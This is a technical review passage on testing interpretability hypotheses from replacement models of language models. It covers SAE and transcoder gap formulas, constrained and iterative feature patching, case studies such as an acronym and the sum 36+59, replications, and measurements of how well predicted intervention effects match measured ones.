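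An average can hide the kind of error a researcher cares about. Geiger and colleagues let the user choose the similarity measure, the distribution of interventions and the summary statistic. In one of their examples, the base model adds two whole numbers and the simpler model adds only multiples of ten. If numbers are translated by rounding down to a multiple of ten, both models give 30 for 12 + 25, but for 17 + 25 the base model's 42 becomes 40 while the simpler model gives 30. The average error is 4.5. A researcher could equally report that the simpler model is exactly right 55% of the time, or that its worst error is 10. For a safety claim about rare behavior, the worst error may be the only figure that matters.

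A coarser choice of outcome makes the condition easier to meet. Many causal hypotheses claim only that A raises B, so the replacement model can get the amount wrong as long as it gets the direction right. Both models start from the same values if the replacement model includes its stored errors, and then

effect in base model = effect in replacement model + gap

where the gap is the difference between the two models after the intervention. The direction carries over whenever the gap is smaller in size than the predicted effect. If the replacement model predicts that a logit will fall by 3, and the gap is at most 1, the logit in the base model falls by at least 2.

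Before stating a hypothesis, researchers usually simplify further by pruning an attribution graph and grouping its features into supernodes, which are hand-made sets of features that play the same part on a prompt. The hypothesis is then about a third causal model, coarser than the replacement model. Geiger and colleagues show that any simplification that assigns separate groups of variables to the variables of a simpler model consists of three operations: removing variables, merging variables, and merging values. Forming a supernode merges variables, and reporting only "up" or "down" merges values. Pruning resembles removing variables but is cruder, because it drops the paths through a removed variable, whereas proper removal connects that variable's causes directly to its effects.

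If the supernode graph is an exact abstraction of the replacement model, and the replacement model is an exact abstraction of the base model, then the graph is also an exact abstraction of the base model. If the abstractions are only approximate, an error in either one can make the conclusion about the base model false. A clear result on supernodes in the replacement model tests only whether the graph is a good abstraction of the replacement model, not whether the replacement model is a good abstraction of the base model.

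### The gap with sparse autoencoders

The largest possible size of the gap depends on what a construction replaces and what it holds fixed. The gap formulas below are derived here from the definitions of the constructions and are not published results. In each formula, the gap at a site is the base model's value minus the replacement model's value after matching interventions on both models.

Take a single SAE whose error e the researcher has recorded and added back. An intervention changes the feature strengths from a to a′. Since e = x − W_dec a − b_dec, the replacement model's activation becomes

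W_dec a′ + b_dec + e = x + W_dec (a′ − a)

The right-hand side is the activation that results from adding W_dec (a′ − a) directly to the base model, so the gap is zero for any a′. It stays zero through to the output because the layers after the SAE are the same in both models. Even an untrained SAE would pass this test, just as it would match the base model's outputs. Ablating a feature in this setup is an experiment on the base model itself, and the only open question is whether the feature represents what its label suggests.

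At the edited site, running the encoder on the new activation may not return the strengths that the researcher set. For example, suppose the dictionary consists of the three directions at 120 degrees from each other that were used earlier to explain superposition. If feature 1 has strength 1 and the researcher sets feature 2 to 1 as well, the resulting vector has inner products of 1/2, 1/2 and −1 with the three directions. An encoder that reads along them and applies a ReLU therefore returns strengths of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, rather than 1, 1 and 0. Half of the vector now counts as error, although the same dictionary rebuilt the original activation perfectly. To avoid this, researchers can compare activations at later sites or treat the strengths they set as the feature strengths at the edited site.

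Now add a second SAE further downstream, also with a stored error. The intervention upstream changes the activation at the downstream site from x₂ to x₂′ in the base model. The replacement model computes the same x₂′, passes it through the downstream SAE, and adds the old error e₂. If e₂′ is the error that the SAE makes on x₂′, the reconstruction is x₂′ − e₂′, and so

gap = x₂′ − (x₂′ − e₂′ + e₂) = e₂′ − e₂

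The gap is the change in the downstream error. In one dimension, suppose the downstream activation is 10 and the SAE reconstructs it as 9, which leaves a stored error of 1. After the intervention, the activation in the base model is 6 and the SAE reconstructs it as 5.8, so the new error is 0.2. The replacement model adds the stored error to 5.8 and gets 6.8. The gap is 6 − 6.8 = −0.8, which equals the new error minus the old one, 0.2 − 1.

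The base model's activation fell by 4, but the replacement model's fell by only 3.2. Leaving out the stored error would not have changed this, since the reconstruction alone also falls by 3.2, from 9 to 5.8. Storing the error corrects the starting activation but does not change the predicted effect at that site. The gap between the two models' effects depends on how much the reconstruction error changes under the intervention, not on how large it is, so even a large error would cause no gap if it stayed constant.

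If the researcher recomputes the downstream error after the intervention, the replacement model gives x₂′ − e₂′ + e₂′ = x₂′ and the gap vanishes. But part of the effect then passes through the error, which no feature describes. The gap with stored errors is exactly the part of the change at that site that the features miss, so comparing the two versions reveals that part. With more than one SAE downstream, the gaps accumulate because the layers in between pass on the gap from the earlier site and the error at the later site also changes.

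### The gap with transcoders

In a local replacement model built from PLTs, a transcoder and a constant error stand in for each MLP layer. Suppose an intervention upstream changes a layer's input from x to x + δ, and both models keep their attention patterns and normalization denominators frozen. The base model's layer now outputs MLP(x + δ). The replacement model gives TC(x + δ) + e, where e = MLP(x) − TC(x). Subtracting one from the other gives

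gap = [MLP(x + δ) − MLP(x)] − [TC(x + δ) − TC(x)]

This is the change in the MLP's output minus the change in the transcoder's output. For a small δ, where both functions are smooth, it is approximately

gap ≈ (J_MLP − J_TC) δ

J is the Jacobian at x, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each output changes with each input.

The usual training objective compares the outputs of the transcoder and the MLP, not their Jacobians. Suppose an MLP computes MLP(x) = x and every training input is 1. The transcoder TC(x) = 1 then fits the data perfectly, but its output is constant, so if an intervention adds δ to the input, the transcoder misses the whole effect, which is δ. The transcoder TC(x) = x + 5 has an error of −5 on every input but predicts the effect of every intervention exactly.

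Varied training data rules out the first of these transcoders. The gap is again the change in error from x to x + δ, so if the transcoder's output is within η of the MLP's at both points, the gap is at most 2η. A transcoder that fits well over a broad region can still have wrong Jacobians there, but this matters only for very small perturbations. The bound doesn't help once an intervention pushes the input outside that region. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a CLT with no error on its training distribution might still have learned a different function, with large errors on unfamiliar inputs, which interventions often produce. A preliminary note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explores matching the Jacobians directly.

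These formulas describe one layer. A gap at one layer changes the input to the next, and Ameisen and colleagues found that in the 18-layer model, discrepancies compound across layers after an intervention.

For a CLT, the replacement for one MLP's output also depends on features that read at earlier layers. The gap at layer ℓ, when the intervention acts on the residual stream, becomes

gap = [change in MLP_ℓ's output] − [W_dec,1→ℓ Δa_1 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ Δa_ℓ]

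where Δa_k is the change in the strengths of the features that read at layer k. Suppose the perturbation enters the residual stream just before layer ℓ. The earlier features have already taken their values, so every Δa_k with k below ℓ is zero, and only the features that read at layer ℓ can respond. If the CLT rebuilds this layer's output mostly from earlier features, most of the MLP's response will be missing. The fork is the extreme case. It computes b entirely from x, so when someone sets a to 0, none of the change reaches b.

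### What each construction can test

Researchers can test a hypothesis about the base model using a replacement model alone only if the gap between the two models is zero, or if they have independent reason to think it is small. Otherwise, the result is a prediction that they still need to test in the base model.

| Construction | Gap after an intervention | What it can test in principle |
|---|---|---|
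| One SAE, error held fixed | None | Whether a feature at that site affects the output or a later activation |
| Several SAEs, errors held fixed | Change in the downstream errors | Effects of features on later features, if the downstream errors barely change |
| Several SAEs, errors recomputed | None | Any effect of a feature intervention, but part of the effect may pass through errors |
| PLTs, errors held fixed | MLP's change minus the transcoder's change | Chains of features across layers, if the transcoders still fit the altered inputs |
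| CLT, errors held fixed | MLP's change minus the change written by features at that layer and earlier ones | Effects of features on the output, but not reliably which layers carry them |

A single SAE can test more than the table may suggest, because a second SAE can measure downstream features without being part of the replacement. A researcher can change a feature at one site, run the rest of the base model, and apply the second SAE's encoder to the downstream activations. This measures the effect of one feature on another without creating a gap, since the second SAE's reconstruction is not fed back into the model. However, each hypothesis needs its own experiment. Researchers accept the gap with transcoders because transcoders give all the direct connections between features at once.

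If a transcoder-based replacement model and the base model use the same frozen attention patterns, the direct path from one feature to another has the same weights in both. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an experiment on the base model is then almost bound to confirm a direct edge in an attribution graph. Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting feature B, B exciting feature C, and C raising token X. Suppressing A will lower B almost regardless of how good the transcoder is. The test is whether C and X also fall, because these effects depend on how the base model's own MLP layers respond.

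*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism, a species that biologists study in place of another. The comparison fits how researchers form hypotheses better than how they test them. In testing, they usually take the features from the transcoder but measure their effects in the base model.

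## Carrying out a feature intervention in the base model

To test a hypothesis that came from a replacement model, researchers usually change the features in the base model. For a feature that writes to one place, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the base model on the prompt and use the dictionary's encoder to compute the feature's strength, a.
2. Choose a new strength, a′.
3. Add (a′ − a) d to the base model's activation, where d is the direction that the feature writes.
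4. Run the remaining layers, and compare the output and the later features with those of the unchanged run.

For example, take an activation of (2, 3) and a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 3. Setting the strength to 0 gives

(2, 3) + (0 − 3) × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, 0.6)

Ablating a feature does not necessarily remove everything the activation has along that feature's direction. The original activation has an inner product of 3.6 with the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the feature accounts for only 3 of this. The other 0.6 comes from the rest of the reconstruction or from the reconstruction error, and it remains after the ablation. A later layer that reads along this direction will still pick up a weak signal even though the feature is off.

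For a transcoder feature, the researcher adds the change to the MLP layer's output, because that is where the feature writes.

### Features that write to many layers

Step 3 assumes that the feature writes one vector in one place. A CLT feature writes a separate vector at each of many layers, so changing only one would test only part of an edge in the attribution graph.

Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding the change at every layer while the model runs can count the feature's effect twice. Suppose a feature with strength 1 writes one unit to the output of MLP 2 and one unit to the output of MLP 3. In the base model, MLP 3 outputs its unit only because it copies what MLP 2 wrote. The two layers together contribute 2, so removing the feature should bring the total to 0. But subtracting a unit from MLP 2 leaves MLP 3 with nothing to copy, so both outputs drop to 0. Subtracting the feature's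 second unit from MLP 3 then brings its output, and the total, to −1. The excess can become large over many layers.

### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching. It works as follows:

1. Run the base model on the prompt, and record the MLP outputs, feature strengths and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers and a new strength a′ for the feature.
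3. For each layer ℓ in the range, compute y′_ℓ = y_ℓ + (a′ − a) d_ℓ, where y_ℓ is the recorded MLP output and d_ℓ is the vector that the feature writes to that layer.
4. Run the base model again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these values and the attention patterns fixed at their recorded ones. After the range, let the MLP layers compute their outputs as usual.

In the example above, this fixes both MLP outputs at 1 − 1 = 0, which gives the correct total. The method changes each MLP output in the range by exactly the amount the feature wrote and lets the base model's MLP layers respond afterward.

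The MLP layers inside the range cannot respond to the intervention because their outputs are fixed. Suppose the feature reads at layer 1 and the range ends at layer 5. The intervention may weaken a feature at layer 3, but this cannot change the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5. Ending the range earlier would let more layers respond but would leave out more of what the feature writes. Extending it to the last layer would include every vector the feature writes, but no MLP layer could respond, so the experiment would not test how the model reacts. No choice of range therefore measures the feature's whole effect.

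### Iterative patching

The alternative, iterative patching, lets features inside the range respond:

1. Set the feature to its new strength and compute the changed residual stream at the next layer.
2. Run that layer's encoder on the changed stream, so that its features take new strengths. Features that were off may turn on.
3. Rebuild the MLP output from the new strengths, and repeat for each layer up to the end of the range.
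4. Put the resulting residual stream back into the base model and run the remaining layers.

Iterative patching includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching leaves out. But within the range of patched layers, the transcoder computes those effects instead of the base model's MLP layers. If the transcoder gets a step wrong, iterative patching will reproduce the mistake instead of exposing it. Errors can also cascade, because the method encodes and decodes the features again at every layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking the edges of a graph.

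### Which predictions are at risk

With attention frozen, an experiment on the base model is almost certain to confirm a direct edge. In the earlier example, a feature with strength 2 has an edge of weight 1.6 to a later feature. If the constrained patching range covers every layer at which the first feature writes before the second one reads, no MLP layer between them can respond to the intervention. Ablating the first feature then lowers the second one's value before the threshold by 1.6, provided that the normalization denominators are also fixed. This would happen regardless of the transcoder's quality, so only the knock-on effects further along the chain test the graph.

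Researchers can separate the two kinds of effect by running the same intervention twice, once as usual and once with all other features frozen. Hanna and Ameisen did this in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct next word is "an" because the model is about to say "accountant". The graphs contained features for the planned word, which appeared to activate features for saying "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero where a model had succeeded and multiplied them by five where it had failed. For words that take "an", zeroing the features lowered the probability of the correct article, and multiplying them raised it. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

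Most of the planning features' effect must pass through other features, as the graphs suggest. With those other features frozen, zeroing the planning features did much less harm, and multiplying them hurt about as often as it helped. Without this test, the results above could also mean that the "accountant" features directly make the word "an" more likely. The interventions had almost no effect on words that take "a", perhaps because "a" is the more common article and the models produce it by default.

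A graph can also predict that an effect will be small. In a graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path to "basketball" starts from the name and another from the word "sport". Ameisen and colleagues found that ablating the features on either path had a large effect on the score for "basketball" but a smaller effect on the features on the other path. A single chain running through both groups of features would not produce this pattern.

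### Case study: an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for saying each word's first letter in the right place. These letter features then activate features for saying "DAG". "National" has little influence, possibly because it acts mainly through the attention patterns, which are fixed in the graph.

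The researchers grouped the features into supernodes and set the features in each one to the negative of their original strength. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter. Suppressing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for saying "DA", which fits the graph, where the model combines the two letters.

In the graph, "Analytics" also affects the output mostly through features at layer 13 and later. If the patching range ends before layer 13, those features can respond, so changing where it ends within the earlier layers should eventually make little difference. Past layer 13, the effect should shrink as the range includes more of the features that carry it. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by varying the last layer of the range for each "Analytics" feature. This is a more demanding test than checking whether the score for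 "DAG" falls, because it checks where in the model the steps happen.

### Case study: 36 + 59

The second case study examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The graph shows several parallel paths. In the path that computes the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 ("_6" and "_9") activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, using features for numbers near 30 or near 59, and lead to a feature for sums of about 92. Combining the last digit with this estimate gives 95.

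The "_6 + _9" feature works like an entry in a lookup table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such a step. Before the threshold, a feature's value is a sum of its inputs. If u(m) is what the first number contributes and v(n) is what the second contributes, then

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both brackets on the left must be above the threshold. Then at least one bracket on the right must also be above it, so the feature will wrongly be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore cannot go from the two numbers to a general feature for their sum in one step.

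The interventions mostly agreed with the graph:

| Supernode suppressed | What happened |
|---|---|
| "_6" | The last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 |
| "_9" | The model answered 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The size path weakened, and the last-digit path did not |
| "_6 + _9" | The model spread its answers over a range of about 5 |
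| "Sum ends in 95" | The model spread its answers over a wider range |

Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into numbers like the answer 98. One could explain it by supposing that, without the 6, the model adds the 9 to itself and gets 18, so it writes 8 as the last digit and takes the 9 in front from the size path. But then suppressing "_9" should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, and it answered 91.

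The failed prediction is only weak evidence against the graph, however. The graph implied that the answer would have the wrong last digit but be about the right size, and both 98 and 91 fit that. The prediction that the model would add the remaining digit to itself was a separate guess about what the model does when one of its inputs is missing, which doesn't happen in ordinary addition problems.

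### Choices that make the tests easier to pass

Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse. They usually change whole supernodes, pick the layer range that gives the largest effect, and push features well past zero. They have a reason for each choice, but each choice also makes a positive result less informative.

The researchers group features because many features on a prompt seem to do the same job, so when one is changed, the others still do it. Three features in the acronym graph respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter, D, matters for the acronym. In another test, the researchers collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. They tried to group features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed, so they did it by hand.

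Grouping features by hand is risky when they look alike but act differently. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, features with similar top examples and similar promoted words often have different causal effects. If one feature in a supernode raises a word's logit by 3 and another lowers it by 1, suppressing both lowers the logit by 2. The test would appear to confirm that the whole group promotes the word, although the second feature does the opposite.

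Constrained patching requires choosing a range of layers, and no range is the correct one. For each supernode in the acronym study, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range that suppressed the logit most. The reported effect on the logit is therefore larger than a typical range would have given. The effects they report on other supernodes are less inflated by this choice, since they did not choose the range to maximize those effects. But a range that strongly affects the output will often strongly affect the features leading to it.

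The strength of the push matters most. Setting a feature to −1 times its original value changes it by twice as much as ablating it. In the numerical example, the activation becomes

(2, 3) + (−3 − 3) × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, −1.8)

The inner product with the feature's direction falls from 3.6 to −2.4. An encoder never outputs a negative strength, so the researcher puts the feature in a state that no prompt can produce.

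Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero often doesn't change the output meaningfully. They suspect that the features play the expected part but that an intervention captures only some of the mechanism. This fits the limits of constrained patching, which leaves out what a feature writes after the patched layers and blocks some responses within them. The number of features in a supernode also matters. Suppressing the supernode for saying "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect at −1 but a clear effect at −5. This supernode contains one feature, compared with six for the first letter, and affects the output mostly through the features for "DA".

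These explanations are plausible, but a mistaken graph could also produce a weak effect when the feature is set to zero. Even if a feature matters only slightly, a large enough push along its direction may change the answer. Reporting the effect at several strengths, including zero, and applying pushes of the same size to random features both make it easier to distinguish a mistaken graph from the other explanations.

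Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader check without these aids. They ablated single features over a fixed range of three layers and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted influence and measured effect.

### The circuit-tracer library and other replications

In May 2025, two months after the original work, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025), an open-source library for building attribution graphs and changing features. The library uses iterative patching by default but also offers constrained patching and direct-effects patching, the last of which blocks knock-on effects. The default matters when comparing results because the same change to a feature can have different effects under each method.

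Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They found Texas features on the Dallas prompt and California features on a matching prompt about Oakland. Using constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. Before the intervention, the most likely next word was "Austin", at 44%. Afterward it was "Sacramento", at 30%, and "Austin" had fallen to 9%.

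They also tested a Spanish prompt, "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). When they set the features for Spanish to −2 times their original values, Gemma continued in English.

The experiments show that the original results are not limited to Anthropic's models. The experiments are less useful as evidence about normal computation in Gemma, because the interventions were very strong. Multiplying the feature in the numerical example by −4 would turn (2, 3) into (−7, −9), which is more than three times as long and points in almost the opposite direction. The distortion in a real model would be smaller, since its activations have thousands of coordinates and many other features contribute to them. The replication is also only partly independent. Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who led the original work, are among the library's four authors, and the other two did the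 work as Anthropic fellows.

Several other groups have since built their own versions. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint post by researchers from five organizations, Hanna, Ameisen and Owen Lewis report that these versions have reproduced many of the original findings, though with missing pieces and parts that nobody could interpret. Error nodes often blocked the path the researchers wanted to trace.

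Some findings do not carry over to other models. Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet and then builds the line toward it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom shaped the rest of the line around it. The original finding may well be right about Haiku, but it does not hold for language models in general.

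*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the AI company Goodfire, uses a task that researchers had already explained with other methods. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to predict a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire's CLT also had features that favor larger numbers, but the results were less clear-cut. One highly ranked feature promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another was active only when the starting year ended in 11. A third favored small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

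Goodfire calculated only each feature's direct effect on the output and did not change any features in the model. The replication therefore supports the claim that CLTs find relevant features but does not test the causal steps between them. Goodfire suggests that effects passing through other features might explain some of the odd results, and an intervention could check this.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports that ablating the features and paths picked out by a CLT changed the output probability much more than ablating random ones. This is a fairly weak test, because a method could find important features and still be wrong about how they affect each other.

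Replications may also agree only because they all use transcoders. For addition, other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs show lookup tables instead. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen suggest that transcoders may break up such geometric structures, because their training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. If so, every group that uses transcoders could find the same lookup tables, whether or not they are the best description of what the base model does.

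## How well predicted effects match measured effects

In the case studies, researchers picked the hypotheses by hand and tuned the interventions until they had a visible effect. To find out how often a replacement model's predictions are right in general, researchers have to fix the intervention in advance, apply it to many features, and compare every predicted effect with the measured one. The predictions can come from an attribution graph, which adds up linear effects along paths, or from running the perturbed replacement model, in which features can switch on or off.

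### Ablating every feature on 20 prompts

Ameisen and colleagues tested their attribution graphs by ablating every feature on 20 prompts, using constrained patching, which holds the MLP outputs in the patched layers fixed. They measured how much each ablation changed the model's output probabilities (as a KL divergence) and repeated the test for different ranges of layers. A feature's total influence along all paths predicted this effect best, followed by the weight of its direct edge to the output, and then by its strength.

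A direct edge leaves out every path through other features. Including those paths improved the prediction, which should not have happened if they existed only in the replacement model.

In the second test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature over three layers, starting with the layer where it reads its input, and recorded how much every later feature changed relative to its original strength. The Spearman correlation between the influence predicted from the graph and the measured change averaged 0.72 over the 20 prompts. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence and no measured effect, or the reverse.

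A Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so predictions of 1, 2 and 3 would score perfectly against effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 30. The influence measure has no sign, so Ameisen and colleagues took the absolute value of each measured change. As a result, wrongly predicting whether one feature raises or lowers another does not reduce the correlation. The 0.72 correlation also combines direct edges, which an experiment is almost certain to confirm, with more distant pairs, where the result depends on the base model's own MLP layers. It is good evidence that a graph helps researchers choose which features to test, but weaker evidence that the graph correctly predicts the direction or size of an effect.

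### Perturbing both models

A stricter test is to make the same change in the base model and the local replacement model, then compare the downstream effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the 18-layer model and its local replacement, with attention patterns frozen in both. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones to get a vector of changes for each model. They compared the two vectors by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction, and by normalized squared error, which also depends on size.

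One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error about 0.4. To see how the two figures relate, let c be the cosine similarity and r the length of the predicted change divided by the length of the true one. Then

normalized squared error = 1 + r² − 2rc

With c = 0.8, an error of 0.4 corresponds to r = 1 or r = 0.6, so the predicted changes were about the right size or somewhat too small. This calculation is rough because 0.8 and 0.4 are both averages. Predicting no change would give an error of 1.

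By the same formula, a prediction can have the right direction and still be useless as an estimate of size. If r rises to 3 while c stays at 0.8, the error is 5.2, about five times the error from predicting no change. Something similar happened further downstream, where agreement in direction declined gradually from layer to layer while the errors in size became what Ameisen and colleagues called "catastrophically detrimental".

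The suspected cause of the mismatch between predicted and measured effects is the frozen normalization denominators. Suppose a model divides each activation vector by its length. An activation of (3, 4) has length 5, so the next layer receives (0.6, 0.8). If a perturbation doubles the activation to (6, 8), the base model divides by 10 and the next layer still receives (0.6, 0.8). The local replacement model still divides by 5, so its next layer receives (1.2, 1.6), which passes on in full a perturbation that the base model cancels.

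Ameisen and colleagues used three kinds of perturbation, each at a single token position. They added to the residual stream either the direction that a feature reads or a random direction, or they changed a feature at an earlier layer and followed the effect. They regard the third kind as closest to what ordinary text produces. A random direction may fall in dimensions that the model barely uses, and the replacement model is most sensitive to the directions that features read. For the largest dictionary, cosine similarity in the following layer was around 0.6 to 0.8 across the three kinds, so the headline figure of 0.8 is at the upper end.

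On ordinary text, larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better and match the base model's top token more often, but they did not predict the effects of interventions better. Their predicted effects agreed in direction with the measured ones about as often as those of smaller dictionaries, with slight signs of decline, and their errors in size grew worse over many layers.

PLTs and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. PLTs had lower squared error one layer after the intervention, in a comparison that scaled each perturbation to the same proportion of the next layer's activation. This fits the gap formulas, in which a CLT can miss part of a layer's response. Over several layers, errors in the largest PLTs grew slightly faster. Ameisen and colleagues think the CLT may benefit from its shorter paths, because errors have fewer steps in which to build up.

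### Why the case studies still worked

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results look hard to reconcile with case studies in which most interventions had the effects predicted from the graph. But in a case study, researchers intervene in the base model, which computes the later layers itself, so errors in the replacement model cannot compound during the experiment. Those errors matter only if they led the researchers to a wrong hypothesis.

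The hypothesis also concerns a few selected features or logits, whereas cosine similarity compares the whole activation. If the true change is (1, 2) and the predicted change is (1, 0), the cosine similarity is 0.45, but the prediction is exactly right for any feature that depends only on the first coordinate.

Grouping features into supernodes also makes the direction of an effect easier to predict. If each of six features has a true effect of 1, and each prediction is off by a random, independent amount with a standard deviation of 1, a single prediction has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. The true effects sum to 6, and the predicted sum has a standard deviation of about 2.4, so it has the wrong sign less than 1% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, which would make the benefit smaller.

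Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their predictions are reasonably good a few layers downstream of a perturbation but much worse many layers downstream. They say their circuit descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

### When an intervention changes which features are active

An attribution graph contains only the features that were active before the intervention. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how much this limitation affects the graph's predictions. It uses TopK SAEs, which give every feature a score, keep the k features with the largest positive scores, and set the rest to zero. A feature's margin is how far its score must move for the feature to enter or leave that selection.

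A small change in scores can cause a large change in strengths. Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring of three features, whose scores are 5, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score to 2.8, the third feature replaces the second, and the strengths change from (5, 3.0, 0) to (5, 0, 2.9). A standard graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts (5, 2.8, 0) even though it gets every score right. The length of its error divided by the length of the true change is 0.97, hardly better than the 1 that results from predicting no change.

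Across five public pairs of SAEs at neighboring layers of small Pythia models, 74–89% of single-feature ablations changed which features the next layer's SAE selected. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in feature strengths.

Li's margin graph adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including the inactive ones, and then selects the top k again. The result is exact if the base model's computation between the two layers is linear along the intervention. On the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4, the median relative error after ablating one feature fell from 0.739 to 0.121. Most of the gain comes from reselecting the top k. A control that also tracked inactive features, but compared them with the old cutoff, had an error of 0.516 over a mix of ablations and milder interventions, compared with 0.033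 for the margin graph.

The size of the problem depends on the intervention and on the type of dictionary:

| SAE pair | Change to one feature | Standard graph's error | Margin graph's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, TopK | reduced by 10% | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Same pair | halved | 0.702 | 0.042 |
| Same pair | ablated | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), layers 3 and 4, ReLU | ablated | 0.075 | 0.022 |

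With a ReLU, a feature that switches on rises from zero without a jump. The JumpReLU in the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues is an intermediate case, because a feature that switches on jumps to its threshold but does not push another feature out. Li did not measure graphs built from CLTs, so the 84% figure can't be assumed to hold for them.

Better predictions of features did not give better predictions of behavior. Li wrote the predicted feature strengths back into Pythia-70M and checked how well they reproduced the effects that 4,893 interventions had on the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The margin graph predicted the features more accurately than the standard graph, but its mean error on this preference was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

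The reconstruction error explains this result. In the example with three features, one direction replaces another of about the same strength. If the two directions are perpendicular, the reconstruction moves by about 4.2, even though the scores hardly change. The actual activation may have changed very little, in which case the error must have changed by nearly as much in the opposite direction. Li kept the old error, so nothing canceled the change in the reconstruction. On the public TopK pairs, the change in the reconstruction from features entering and leaving was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the activation. Reusing stored errors would leave this mismatch even if every feature strength were predicted perfectly.

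It also makes predictions over longer distances less accurate. When Li predicted effects two layers ahead by first translating the change into features at the middle layer, the relative error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. The error was 0.053 when Li followed the change through both layers without that translation. Transcoders are less prone to this failure because they replace only the MLP outputs, and the residual stream still carries the original perturbation forward.

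A researcher who needs only the new feature strengths can get them exactly, and often faster, by running the base model again. For 48 interventions at one token position, this took 2.93 milliseconds on an A100 processor, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph.

### How large an intervention can be

Even with the right selection, a linear prediction holds only as long as the model's response stays roughly linear. Guo and colleagues tested this on SAE features of GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts from eleven tasks such as recalling capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. Their predictor is the average over prompts of

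(change made to the activation) · (gradient of the output)

The gradient comes from the base model, so the test concerns linear prediction itself, with no replacement model to add errors of its own.

Predicted and measured effects matched almost exactly when Guo and colleagues pushed activations along a feature's direction by a quarter of the feature's usual variation. The median ratio of measured to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in all four models. When the push was as large as the feature's highest observed strength, the effect was still in the predicted direction for nearly all features. At five times that size, the measured effect per unit of push differed from the prediction by more than half for most features.

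Scores based on how features vary together with behavior did far worse. In each model, a regression coefficient from natural prompts was, at the median, more than a hundred times the measured effect of a small change to the feature. One cause is that features are correlated with each other. If two features are always equally active but the output depends only on the second, a regression on the first finds a perfect relationship, even though changing the first alone has no effect on the output.

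The regression correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect only 17–35% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a miss, and the regression often predicted zero because it lacked information about the feature, since it used activations only from the final token position. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it predicted an effect at or near zero for about a third of the features picked by one ranking method, nearly always because the feature was never active at that position.

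The choice of score also affects which features a researcher would pick. Among candidates that a statistical test had already selected, choosing by gradient found the feature with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 cases, compared with 3 for the test's own ranking and 1 for the regression coefficient.

### Changing several features at once

Most case studies change a whole supernode, which leaves open whether the effects of single features add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed random subsets of the 16 most active SAE features on each prompt and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the reconstruction error. They sampled 384 subsets per prompt, used 256 to fit a model that gives each feature a fixed effect, and tested the model on the other 128.

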